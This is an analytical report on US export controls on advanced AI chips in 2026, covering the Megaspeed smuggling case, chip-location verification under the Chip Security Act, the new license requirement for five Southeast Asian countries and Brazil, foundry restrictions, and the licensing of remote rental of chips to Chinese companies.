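BIS published this after an unsigned paper circulated in Washington warning that "the floodgates have quietly opened", according to a Reuters report in Khaleej Times, *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms* (2026). An industry source told Reuters that exporters had shipped hundreds of thousands of chips through this gap in the controls. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, said that Chinese companies had been buying them, "very likely at scale."

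A BIS official replied that there had never been a loophole, because selling AI chips to Chinese companies without a license was illegal even before the guidance. *美潛在管制漏洞 中企或合法取得輝達Blackwell晶片* (魏) relays this reply from a Bloomberg report on the dispute within the administration. Lawyers quoted in Liu's (2026) *What does Washington’s latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* also saw the guidance as a clarification.

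BIS and McGuire may both be right. Exporters may have misread the regulation and sold chips to Chinese subsidiaries, which would have been a violation under BIS's interpretation. BIS had an obvious interest in that interpretation, because otherwise it had accidentally legalized the sales. 魏 reports that the administration was investigating whether companies had supplied Chinese customers from places such as Singapore and Malaysia.

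Nvidia said the guidance changed nothing for it, because the Commerce Department had imposed the license requirement on it in a separate letter. That letter covers Nvidia's own shipments, but server makers also sell machines containing its chips, and it is unclear whether they had received similar letters. AMD, the other large American supplier, did not immediately answer Reuters' questions.

The figure of "hundreds of thousands" is weak evidence because it comes from one unnamed person and Reuters gave no breakdown. If it is roughly right, purchases by subsidiaries were on a similar scale to smuggling. Epoch's conversions imply that one Blackwell is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, so 200,000 Blackwells would be equivalent to about 500,000 H100s.

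After the guidance, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim called on Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify, according to The Straits Times' *US Senators blast Trump for allowing AI chips to be sent*. A week later, a Republican and a Democratic senator asked the administration to stop foundries such as TSMC from making advanced AI chips for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries (Taipei Times' *Senators urge US government to close chip loophole* (2026)). McGuire had pointed out that BIS was also not enforcing the extra checks that foundries were supposed to make on such customers.

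### Megaspeed

The Megaspeed case involves possible smuggling, possible Chinese ownership, and rental to a Chinese company. Megaspeed was once part of 7Road, a Chinese gaming business. It bought about $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware and rented much of it to Alibaba, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*. Such rental was generally legal at the time.

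The smuggling allegation rests largely on a gap of about 50,000 chips. Bloomberg, as quoted by Epoch AI, found that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, while Nvidia had listed equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Some of the rest could have been in storage or at sites Nvidia had not yet visited, and Epoch allowed for anything from none to all of them having reached China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that his company had "counted every one", as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports. That is hard to reconcile with Bloomberg's numbers unless Nvidia later found the remaining chips.

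The Information has published a larger figure, which CBS News repeats. At least $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips allegedly ended up with Chinese companies through firms linked to a former Megaspeed executive. The estimate comes from people close to her and does not show how many of the chips are in China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with US and local law.

The US government moved slowly. The Commerce Department opened an inquiry in 2024 and asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of its sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia put the company on its internal "no-sell" list a month later (Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*). In mid-November 2026 the Commerce and Justice Departments issued a joint statement on the investigation, and Justice now leads the criminal side (Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed*).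 Prosecutors have not charged Megaspeed.

On November 23 BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies in Southeast Asia to the Entity List, citing a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diversion (Eastland and Diaz, *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*). One of the six is a Singapore unit of Alibaba, which denies ever diverting restricted chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said his department had wanted Megaspeed on the list for months.

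BIS probably acted when it did because of events at Nvidia. Huang had resigned on November 12 over a relationship with the former Megaspeed executive, whom US officials suspect of spying for China. Beijing rejects the accusation. The episode drew attention to how little the Commerce Department had done about Megaspeed. Nvidia reinstated Huang on November 23, and BIS posted the listing hours later.

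McGuire argues that the listing will have almost no effect on Megaspeed's access to Nvidia chips, because TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan and BIS left out "Footnote 4", a designation that extends an Entity List restriction to more foreign-made goods. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* points out that the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips already covers these processors wherever they are made. BIS also now applies a presumption of denial to applications for Megaspeed, whereas it would otherwise review a Malaysian buyer's application case by case. Tom's Hardware has the better argument for the most powerful chips, but the omission could still matter for weaker foreign-made ones.

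The listing adds little in practice to what Nvidia had done 17 months earlier. It may matter more for rental and hosting, because Malaysia's trade ministry has said it will tell the country's data centers not to host or serve any of the seven companies.

### A year without additions

The Megaspeed listing was BIS's first addition of companies to the Entity List since October 9, 2025, more than 13 months earlier. CBS News found that the last gap of a year or more between additions was in 2008.

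The same person said that BIS enforcement officers had found suspicious activity at Southeast Asian sites where suppliers had delivered Nvidia chips, and that their superiors took no action. Other former officials blamed Kessler for insisting on deciding everything himself, as he reportedly does with licenses. All four of CBS's sources are anonymous and no longer work at the Commerce Department, which did not respond to their account. But the Federal Register gives the dates of the additions, and Bessent has publicly criticized the department for failing to follow through.

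Prosecutors continued to bring cases during the pause. They charged three Chinese nationals in November 2025 with smuggling chips through countries including Thailand and Malaysia, and brought the Supermicro case in March 2026 (Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*). But prosecution is a slow way to stop deliveries, since it requires evidence of a crime, whereas BIS can list a company because of a risk and cut off its supply at once.

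On-site checks could narrow the uncertainty about how much smuggling goes undetected, but their value depends on how well inspectors can recognize deception. Allen told a House committee in *Written Testimony* that smugglers who knew an inspection was coming have passed off other servers as the ones they had already sent to China. Epoch's list includes a $120 million order so large that Nvidia insisted on inspecting the installation. An inspection also establishes only where the chips are on the day of the visit.

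In May 2026 the Senate passed a bill that would give whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines collected in successful cases and require BIS to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report (*Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*). The bill still has to pass the House.

### Checking where a chip is

The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have a way to show whether they have been diverted. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026. On December 3, Senate Banking Committee Chairman Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to include it in the annual defense bill, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The act is not yet law, but Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century.

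Tracking chips is only one of the options under the Chip Security Act, though people often describe the bill as requiring it. The committee's version, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), gives the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism", which can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, including "periodic on-site audits". According to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화*, the committee did not make location tracking or a remote off-switch compulsory, and it let the Commerce Secretary waive some requirements if they would harm American competitiveness. The bill's effect therefore depends largely on which mechanism the department chooses.

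The most demanding option is a location check by "ping", in which a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the round trip. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip that replies to a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds can be at most 500 kilometers away. It could be in Kuala Lumpur but not in Shenzhen. A slow reply is less informative because network congestion can also cause delays. A disconnected chip doesn't reply at all, and someone then has to find out why.

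In March 2026 SIA, the chipmakers' association, which counts Nvidia as a member, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about his account.

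Nvidia itself has since weakened the industry's objection. On November 30 it announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialize in renting out AI chips must install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report where processors are. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software currently covers more than 100,000 chips, which may be fewer than Megaspeed alone imported. Nvidia also promised physical checks after delivery but has not announced penalties for customers who refuse to cooperate. The software shows that tracking is possible when customers accept it, but it is less clear whether it would work against smugglers determined to defeat it.

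Even a perfect location check would not detect a Chinese company renting chips abroad, because the chips stay where the exporter said they would be. It also would not show that the company running a chip in Malaysia has a Chinese parent.

### What is known about individual countries

None of these figures shows what share of the chips sent to a particular country end up serving China. Epoch's estimate is a total for all smuggling, and its list of cases identifies companies and people rather than destinations. Assigning the cases to countries would also be hard. Megaspeed, for example, is based in Singapore and had data centers in Malaysia, so a chip it diverted could count toward either country's share.

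The best country-level evidence concerns Malaysia. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch considers the difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. The direction of the gap also fits smuggling, because smugglers have less reason to hide the trade from Chinese customs than from Malaysian customs. But two countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port, and not every server contains AI chips.

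Even if all $3 billion was smuggling, the diversion rate would depend on how many chips Malaysia received lawfully. Investigators and journalists have also paid particular attention to Southeast Asia, so more cases would come to light there than in a country with as much smuggling but less scrutiny. BIS may have confidential evidence for singling out Malaysia and four other countries in November. The public evidence shows that diversion through Southeast Asia is a real problem, but it is not enough to rank those five countries against each other or against the Gulf states.

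## What have the controls done to deliveries in Southeast Asia and among close allies?

The November 2026 rule affects Southeast Asian countries mainly as buyers of AI chips and close allies as makers of them. A Malaysian company now needs US approval to receive the chips it has ordered. A Japanese or German company usually does not. However, factories in Taiwan and South Korea have stopped some shipments because of who designed the chips.

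### The license requirement for five countries

The new license requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also applies when chips pass from one company to another inside any of these countries.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gives diversion as its reason but describes the risk in two ways. The summary of the rule calls it "higher-than-normal", and a few pages later the rule calls it "unacceptable". An unacceptable risk would be a reason to refuse every application. BIS chose case-by-case review, so it presumably meant something closer to "higher-than-normal", a risk that inspections and license conditions can reduce.

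Two of the factors in that review, the country's export controls and its cooperation with BIS, depend on the buyer's government. A university in Bangkok that can explain exactly what it will do with 500 chips still cannot improve Thai customs checks.

American companies and their subsidiaries are exempt, provided the supplier reports each transaction by the first business day of the following month. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the report has to identify:

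- the companies involved and their ultimate parents
- the final destination and any additional end users
- the product, its classification and its TPP
- the quantity and the date

BIS will therefore learn how many chips American companies receive in the five countries, but only after delivery. The exemption leaves the other controls in place, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), so an American company that rents large amounts of computing power to Chinese customers may still need a license. The exemption may not last, since President Trump has recently talked about restricting the data centers that American companies run abroad, though it is unclear what policy will follow.

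### Two identical orders

Suppose an American hyperscaler and a Malaysian operator each order 10,000 H200s from the same server maker on the same day. Each has an empty data center with power in Malaysia, neither has Chinese customers, and the server maker can deliver in 40 days. The table uses two license waiting times from the earlier evidence, 62 and 180 days. Neither is specific to AI chips.

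| | American hyperscaler | Malaysian operator |
|---|---|---|
| Destination license | Not needed | Needed, with case-by-case review |
| Supplier's paperwork | Report in the month after shipment | Application before shipment |
| Shipment if a license takes 62 days | Day 40 | Day 62 |
| Shipment if a license takes 180 days | Day 40 | Day 180 |
| Shipment if BIS refuses | Day 40 | Never |

If the review takes 62 days, the Malaysian operator loses 22 days of computing, or 220,000 chip-days. If it takes 180 days, the operator loses 140 days, or 1.4 million chip-days.

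A chip shortage would widen the difference. If the server maker has only 10,000 chips to sell that month, it has good reason to offer them to the hyperscaler, because BIS cannot block that sale by refusing a license. The Malaysian operator would then wait for the next batch even if its license arrived quickly. A bank choosing between the two projects would see the same difference in risk.

The Malaysian operator could instead rent its building to the American hyperscaler, which would own the chips and receive them without a license. Malaysia would have as many chips as if the operator had bought them. The operator would earn rent for space and electricity, and the hyperscaler would collect the revenue from computing.

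### Shipments since November 19

Nvidia has told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, the Financial Times reported on November 26 (The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026)). Dell and Supermicro, which build servers around Nvidia's chips, told buyers there that Nvidia would not let their orders ship. The newspaper's three sources did not know whether the halt was temporary (full text in CNA's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*).

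For most local buyers, the halt probably changed little at first. Their suppliers had needed a license since November 19, and BIS can take nine days for its first review alone, so hardly any could have had one a week later. Servers already in transit are the exception, because the rule gives them a conditional 30-day grace period, according to Morrison Foerster. The halt would matter much more if it also covered American companies, which need no license, but the Financial Times does not say whether it does.

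Neither Nvidia nor the server makers have said how many servers are delayed. Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, said on November 27 that he could not confirm the halt, according to The Korea Times' *Singapore 'engaging' with local firms over US chip restrictions* (2026). A customs specialist at the consulting firm PwC says shipments to Singapore are stalling while companies and suppliers work out which documents they need (The Business Times' *The opportunity for Singapore in tighter export controls*). PwC sells advice on such problems, but the specialist's description fits the other reports.

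Aolani, a Singapore cloud company, planned to lease advanced computing power to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Some of Aolani's bankers have stopped issuing credit worth about $500 million, and ByteDance may drop the deal, according to CNA. The lost financing has more to do with the customer than with the location, because the new control on data centers serving Chinese companies would also apply if Aolani built in Norway.

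#### Why Singapore's sales figures mislead

Nvidia recorded $104 billion of revenue through its Singapore subsidiary in 2025, 72% more than a year earlier. The subsidiary also records some of Nvidia's sales to Taiwan and China, so this figure doesn't show how much trade with Singapore is at risk. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong says most chips recorded as sales to Singapore go straight to other countries. In 2025, according to HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*, Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue from chip sales but only 1% of the chips in use.

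The license requirement depends on where the chips go. If a customer pays for a server in Singapore and receives it in Japan, the destination does not trigger the requirement. Wong expects some effect on trade passing through Singapore but is more worried about local companies and data centers that use the chips.

Resellers have a harder time. A Singapore company now also needs a license to sell controlled chips to a buyer in Singapore or any of the other four countries, unless the buyer qualifies for the American exemption. The company may have to find out who will use the chips remotely, and The Business Times notes that it may not easily know.

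#### Forecasts

The Wall Street Journal expects shipments to resume once Nvidia has tightened its vetting of partners in the region, according to Diario TI's *NVIDIA suspende envíos de servidores a cuatro países del sudeste asiático*. Better vetting would help Nvidia avoid suspicious buyers, but an honest Malaysian operator would still need a license.

Analysts at Fitch Ratings predict that investment in data centers across the Asia-Pacific region will slow and become more selective. This is plausible for projects like Aolani's, but whether it holds for the whole region depends on how much of the lost investment American companies replace, since they can still build there without a destination license.

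### The refused ByteDance and Alibaba applications

BIS appears to have kept a large number of chips out of Southeast Asia before the November rule. It refused applications from ByteDance and Alibaba for more than 1.1 million chips for data centers in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, according to HeadTopics' *US-Exportgenehmigungen* (2026). The German-language article is mainly about records of AI chip licenses for China that House Foreign Affairs Committee chairman Brian Mast published on November 19, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026).

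The headquarters test probably explains the refusals, because the relaxed review policy of January 2026 did not cover Chinese companies' sites in third countries.

Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* reports that Alibaba received approval for 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 chips it requested overall, while Tencent, Baidu and BYD got everything they asked for. Some of the chips Alibaba did not get may be the ones refused for Southeast Asia, so adding the two figures could count them twice.

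If all 1.1 million chips were H200s, they would have had about 1.7 times as much computing power as Epoch's median estimate for all the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025, and would have needed nearly 1.4 gigawatts of electricity. But a company can apply for more chips than it has money or buildings for, so 1.1 million is an upper limit on the deliveries that BIS prevented. The loss to the region is smaller still if other companies bought chips there and rented them to ByteDance, as Aolani planned to do.

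### How Singapore and Malaysia have responded

Two Singapore ministries said in a joint statement on November 17 that the government was studying the new measure (AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026)). The same day, Wong offered to help American officials check how companies in Singapore use their chips. He said the government tracks the chips in local data centers and knows "exactly how they are deployed". Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, also met Kessler, the head of BIS. They agreed to work on practical arrangements for "trusted access", but have not announced any.

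Singapore has helped with such checks before. American officials inspected Megaspeed's site there in June 2025, but BIS did not put the company on the Entity List until 17 months later. Local cooperation can give inspectors access, but enforcement still depends on BIS acting on what they find.

Wong has been careful about how far this cooperation goes. "We do not enforce America's export controls," he said in Canberra on November 24, but added that companies should not use Singapore to get around them. Singapore can prosecute a company under its own law for a false customs declaration, but not necessarily for breaking a US license condition.

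Malaysia introduced its own control more than a year before the American rule. Since July 14, 2025, exporting powerful US AI chips from Malaysia, or moving them through the country, has required a trade permit and at least 30 days' notice to the authorities. Profit by Pakistan Today's *Malaysia imposes trade permit rule on U.S.-made AI chip exports* (2025) describes the measure as a way to close a gap while officials decided whether to add the chips to Malaysia's list of strategic goods.

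Malaysia's permit requirement covers chips that leave the country or pass through it, so it could help stop smuggling, but it does not affect Chinese customers' use of chips that stay in Malaysian data centers. Smugglers who lie on customs forms are also unlikely to apply for a permit. The Decoder's *Malaysia tightens grip on US AI chip shipments* therefore overstates the permit's reach in concluding that it effectively makes Malaysia an extension of US export controls. BIS evidently did not consider the requirement sufficient, although it may count in Malaysia's favor when BIS reviews individual licenses.

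Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on November 18 that data center operators should comply with the new American restrictions. He was unsure how they would affect individual companies' financing. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data center investment since 2021.

Both governments have strong reasons to cooperate. BIS has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with measures including import restrictions and further license requirements. But Chinese companies are important customers and investors, and the Fitch analysts expect governments in the region to find it harder to keep both that business and their access to American technology.

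### What reaches a buyer in Japan or Germany

Most sales of AI chips to companies in close allied countries need no license, but three kinds of rules still apply.

The first are customer checks, which require an exporter to obtain information about how a foreign data center vets its customers, including whether Chinese companies or individuals own or control any of them. Suppose a German cloud company orders 5,000 chips for Frankfurt and declines to answer because its contracts are confidential. According to Holland & Knight, the exporter then counts as knowing about a forbidden use and needs a license. The National Law Review reads the rule a little less strictly and treats the refusal as a red flag that the exporter has to resolve before shipping. On that reading, the exporter could look for the answer elsewhere. Either way, refusing could delay the German company's order by weeks, even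 though the order would need no license if the company answered.

Reexport rules apply when a buyer sends the chips to another country. A Japanese distributor can buy 500 chips without a license, but it needs one to sell them to a university in Thailand. A German company also needs a license to move its own servers from Frankfurt to its Singapore office. An American company could make the same move without a license if it reported the transfer. The new requirement therefore puts some allied companies at a disadvantage in Southeast Asia, even though they can buy the chips at home without a license.

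Allied buyers also have to plan for changes to the list. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the original five after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser, according to A&O Shearman. Nothing suggests that Japan or Germany will be added next, but a company planning a data center in a country with weaker export controls cannot assume that deliveries there will stay license-free.

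It is hard to tell whether the controls have raised or lowered deliveries to Japan, Europe or India. License records are not enough where most shipments need no license, and Nvidia may record a sale in a country the chip never enters. Import statistics would be more useful, but they often combine AI servers with ordinary ones. The November rule has been in force for little more than two weeks, so monthly figures cannot yet show its effect. The rule could raise deliveries to Japan if Nvidia sends chips there that it cannot send to Malaysia, or lower deliveries to Germany if customer checks slow orders.

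### Chip factories and designers

Allied countries are more exposed as producers. A Chinese customer could describe an AI processor to a foundry as something harmless. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security introduced extra checks on such customers. Under the main check, certain processors made with 16- or 14-nanometer or more advanced processes are presumed to be AI chips under 3A090.a unless shown otherwise in an accepted way. Newer processes generally have smaller nanometer numbers, and most leading AI chips use 7 or less.

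A designer could overcome the presumption if BIS had approved it by name or if it counted as "authorized" under criteria that include its location. Otherwise, the foundry or an approved packaging firm could attest that the finished chip was below certain limits, such as 30 billion transistors.

The November rule closes the second route, attestation, to any designer that is located in, or has its ultimate parent in, a country in group D:1, D:4 or D:5 or one of the five new countries. Such a designer generally has to be approved or authorized itself. If it is neither, a foundry may need a license to ship its chips to any country, including an ally.

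The presumption was already almost two years old. Under the rule, a large group of designers can no longer get around it by having someone else vouch for their chips. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* instead describes the rule as extending controls to all chips at these process sizes.

#### TSMC and Samsung stop some shipments

TSMC has told staff to halt affected orders at 16 nanometers and below until the customer has a US license, according to two people quoted in The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). Chinese designers can generally still order chips made with older 28- and 40-nanometer processes if the chips don't need high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging. Another source said that some Chinese AI chip designers had been using TSMC's 7-nanometer process until November 19.

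The halt also affects consumer electronics. TSMC makes phone processors for Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo, and both TSMC and Samsung have told consumer electronics customers about suspended shipments. An industry insider expects BIS to license phone chips but thinks the process could significantly delay manufacturing, according to Asianet Newsable's *TSMC, Samsung Reportedly Suspend Some Chip Deliveries To Chinese Customers*. Samsung's Chinese customers include ByteDance and Baidu's chip unit, Kunlun, but it is unclear whether Samsung has stopped deliveries to either.

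Tom's Hardware cites a Nikkei Asia report that TSMC put several shipments to non-Chinese chip designers on hold while it checked whether they complied. One source told Nikkei that the rule would delay deliveries to many chip developers worldwide and hurt young companies in several Asian countries. TSMC also checks orders placed through subsidiaries or intermediaries in Europe, Japan, Taiwan and the United States. A European firm that orders chips for a Chinese partner can expect questions about its shareholders and shipping routes.

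#### Israeli designers

Israel is a close US partner, but its chip design companies cannot qualify as authorized designers. That status is open only to companies headquartered in Taiwan or in country groups A:1 and A:5, and Israel is in neither group. Holland & Knight expects Israeli designers to face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them by name.

Suppose a German and an Israeli company each design a 7-nanometer processor for driverless cars, have TSMC make it, and sell it to the same carmaker in Germany. The German designer can overcome the presumption that its processor is an AI chip if it meets the other criteria for authorized status, and TSMC can then ship the processor without a license. The Israeli designer cannot overcome the presumption, and TSMC's own statement that the chip is too small for a data center no longer helps, because Israel is in group D:4. TSMC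 would therefore need a license to send the Israeli processor to Germany, although an actual AI chip from Nvidia could go there without one.

Even a design company in Israel with an American parent could lose the attestation route, because BIS looks at the designer's location as well as its parent. Designers approved by name avoid this problem. The approved list includes Nvidia, AMD, Apple and the Taiwanese companies MediaTek and Realtek, but no company from mainland China.

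In an April 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) extended the deadline for designers to apply for approved status under this system from April 13 to December 31. If an Israeli company has not yet applied, doing so will not by itself lift the restriction, and TSMC may need a license for the company's chips until BIS makes a decision.

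## When does renting out a chip abroad need a license?

Most chip controls depend on where the hardware goes, but a Chinese company can rent chips in Osaka and use them over a network without moving any hardware. Since November 19, 2026, such a rental has needed a US license if it gives companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent access to more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s. According to BIS, an older rule also covers smaller rentals in which a Chinese company uses more than half of a data center.

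### Why rentals needed no license

The EAR regulate goods, software and technology that one party sends to another. A cloud customer receives none of these, only the results of its own computations. BIS used to advise that a provider of computing capacity "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user" (quoted by WilmerHale), so the service fell outside the EAR. Cloud companies relied on this view for nearly twenty years, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

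Shipping the hardware still required any license that applied to its destination. But an operator that had lawfully received it could rent it to almost anyone. In Japan, neither the delivery nor the rental seemed to require a license.

Tencent made use of this in 2025. ServerNews' *Японское неооблако Datasection предоставит китайской Tencent десятки тысяч подсанкционных чипов NVIDIA B200/B300* relays a Financial Times report that Datasection, a Japanese company that had recently moved from marketing services into AI data centers, reserved most of its first 15,000 Blackwell chips for Tencent for three years. One order of 5,000 B200s for Osaka had 15 times the computing power at which the present threshold is set. A Tokyo company acted as intermediary. All the parties said they were obeying the law, and Datasection said that Nvidia and the US Commerce Department had both approved its use of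 the chips.

ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips provided about a fifth of China's AI computing power by November 2026. Their share of the computing power suitable for training the most advanced models was higher, about a third, because rented chips tend to be in large clusters. UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips* reports that the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expected rentals to reach 24% of China's total by the end of the year, with three-quarters of them in Southeast Asia. The two estimates are close, but ChinaTalk's April estimate was more than a third of the total, so the results depend heavily on the model used.

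### Earlier attempts to close the gap

According to Mondaq's *Throwing Away The Toaster*, BIS wrote in October 2023 that China might use rented computing power to undermine the chip controls, and that the agency was still considering how to respond. The AI Diffusion Rule addressed such rentals indirectly, by controlling the weights of advanced models, which can be exported even though renting out a chip sends nothing abroad. The rule presumed that certain rentals to Chinese developers would end in an unlicensed export of those weights.

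In May 2025 BIS issued warnings instead of enforcing that rule. It called training models for Chinese companies a red flag and said that a foreign company could be added to the Entity List for training a model that might support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence (Mondaq). In January 2026 BIS introduced new licenses for H200-class chips going to China, which require the recipient to screen its customers and keep out unauthorized remote users (Federal Register, 2026).

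Representative Michael Lawler's Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate remote access as it regulates exports, with licenses and penalties. Lawler, a New York Republican, argued that physical export controls let China "access our tech through the cloud," according to Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The House passed the bill by 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, and senators from both parties sponsored a companion bill. It has not become law and will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

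BIS had supported the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the extra authority, but in November it acted without the bill. WilmerHale considers it unclear whether existing law supports every part of the new rule.

BIS gets around the problem by regulating the chip according to its use. For new shipments, this resembles the long-standing controls on goods for missile programs, and the legal basis looks fairly solid. The legal basis is weaker for chips that an operator already has, because the chips don't move when the operator signs a new customer. BIS treats that change of use as a transfer within the country, but a court might decide that BIS is really regulating a service.

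### How section 744.24 works

The new control is section 744.24 of the EAR. Before delivery, the company that exports, reexports or transfers the chips has to apply for the license. After delivery, whoever has the chips has to apply, usually the data center's operator.

The control depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. The Bureau of Industry and Security says it applies to data centers "wherever located." A data center in Norway that serves a Chinese company's Frankfurt subsidiary is covered, and so is one in Johor that serves the parent. Some press summaries wrongly describe it as a control on data centers in embargoed countries.

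National Law Review points out that the text does not cover chips in American data centers, because they have not been exported. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips in Virginia that it can no longer freely rent in Malaysia. ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify this.

#### Counting to 12 million

National Law Review has worked out how much hardware it takes to cross the threshold:

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million |
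|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B300-class chips | 3,888,000 | 4 |

Operators have to add up the chips in "linked" data centers, which share resources, balance workloads and copy data between them so that they work as one. Suppose an operator rents a Chinese company 600 H100s in Osaka and 300 in Tokyo:

- Osaka: 600 × 15,832 = 9.5 million TPP
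- Tokyo: 300 × 15,832 = 4.7 million TPP
- Together: 14.2 million TPP

Neither site reaches the threshold alone, so the rental needs a license only if the two are linked. If the operator runs them separately, the customer has two small clusters instead of one larger one. That matters more for training a model than for answering users' questions, which a company can easily divide between sites.

The threshold is based on how much computing capacity a customer rents, regardless of how long. A customer that rents 1,000 H100s for a day exceeds it, while one that rents 700 for a year does not, even though the second gets about 255 times as much computing. If 757 H100s ran for a year at 40% of their rated speed, they could perform roughly 10^25 operations, a tenth of the amount at which the AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled a model's weights.

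Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer find that the rule does not settle whether an operator with several Chinese customers must combine their capacity. Two unrelated companies that each rent 400 H100s, for example, have 6.3 million TPP individually but 12.7 million together. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) recommends tracking capacity for each customer group. A cautious operator would also track the total for all its Chinese customers, at least until BIS answers the question.

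#### Knowledge and indirect customers

A supplier needs a license only if it has "knowledge" of the forbidden use, but a data center's refusal to describe its customer checks can count as knowledge. The supplier must also be able to show BIS what it learned. The checks extend to indirect ownership and control because BIS wants to stop Chinese companies from avoiding the rule through "corporate restructurings or spinoffs." Holland & Knight notes that considering control as well as ownership broadens the usual idea of an ultimate parent. BIS can also notify a company in writing that particular shipments need a license.

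The control also covers rentals to a non-Chinese company that trains models for a Chinese company, takes part in such training or provides models to a Chinese company. Suppose a Singapore software firm rents 2,000 H100s in Osaka to train a model for a bank in Shanghai. The operator has no contract with the bank, but once it knows about the work, it needs a license to provide the chips for it. Read literally, "providing models" could include a French developer that runs its own model on rented chips and sells access to a company in Beijing.

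A supplier that ships without a license must warn the buyer about later changes of use, and the warning has to mention the threshold, the operator's duty to apply and BIS's guidance on customer checks, according to The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). The supplier must also keep a record of the warning, which will make it difficult for an operator that later takes on a large Chinese customer to claim it wasn't told.

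#### Recommender systems

No license is needed if the Chinese customer uses the computing power only for a commercial recommender system, which ranks or suggests things such as products and videos. BIS considers these systems less of a security threat. A system that generates text, images, software or other new content does not qualify. Anyone relying on the exemption has to report the customer, the TPP and the checks made.

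The exemption could cover a great deal of capacity. DayOne, a Singapore company, runs two of the three sites in Johor, Malaysia, that hold most of the known overseas computing power with likely Chinese tenants. It gets 69% of its revenue from a company with a short-video platform, which ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance. The same chips could both rank videos and train a language model, so the word "exclusively" in the definition has little effect unless somebody checks how the chips are used. Chris McGuire, the former State Department official, told ChinaTalk that a broad reading would create a huge loophole.

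Katten also finds a contradiction in BIS's explanation of the rule. One passage says that operators serving recommender systems may continue for 90 days but then need a license, which would remove most of the exemption. Until BIS resolves the contradiction, companies cannot safely rely on the exemption.

#### The 90 days for existing services

Operators that were already providing this much computing power to Chinese companies need a license by February 17, 2027, to continue. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that they must have received the license by then, not just applied for it. If licenses take 62 days, the official average for 2025, an operator has to apply by December 17, 2026. Operators that miss the deadline face "future export restrictions," which threaten their next delivery. But according to WilmerHale, the rule does not specify which prohibition they would violate by continuing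 without a license.

Many operators do not know how to apply. According to Sözcü's *Nvidia'dan kriz yaratacak hamle*, a cloud executive told the Financial Times that BIS had given no clear directions even though the 90 days had already started.

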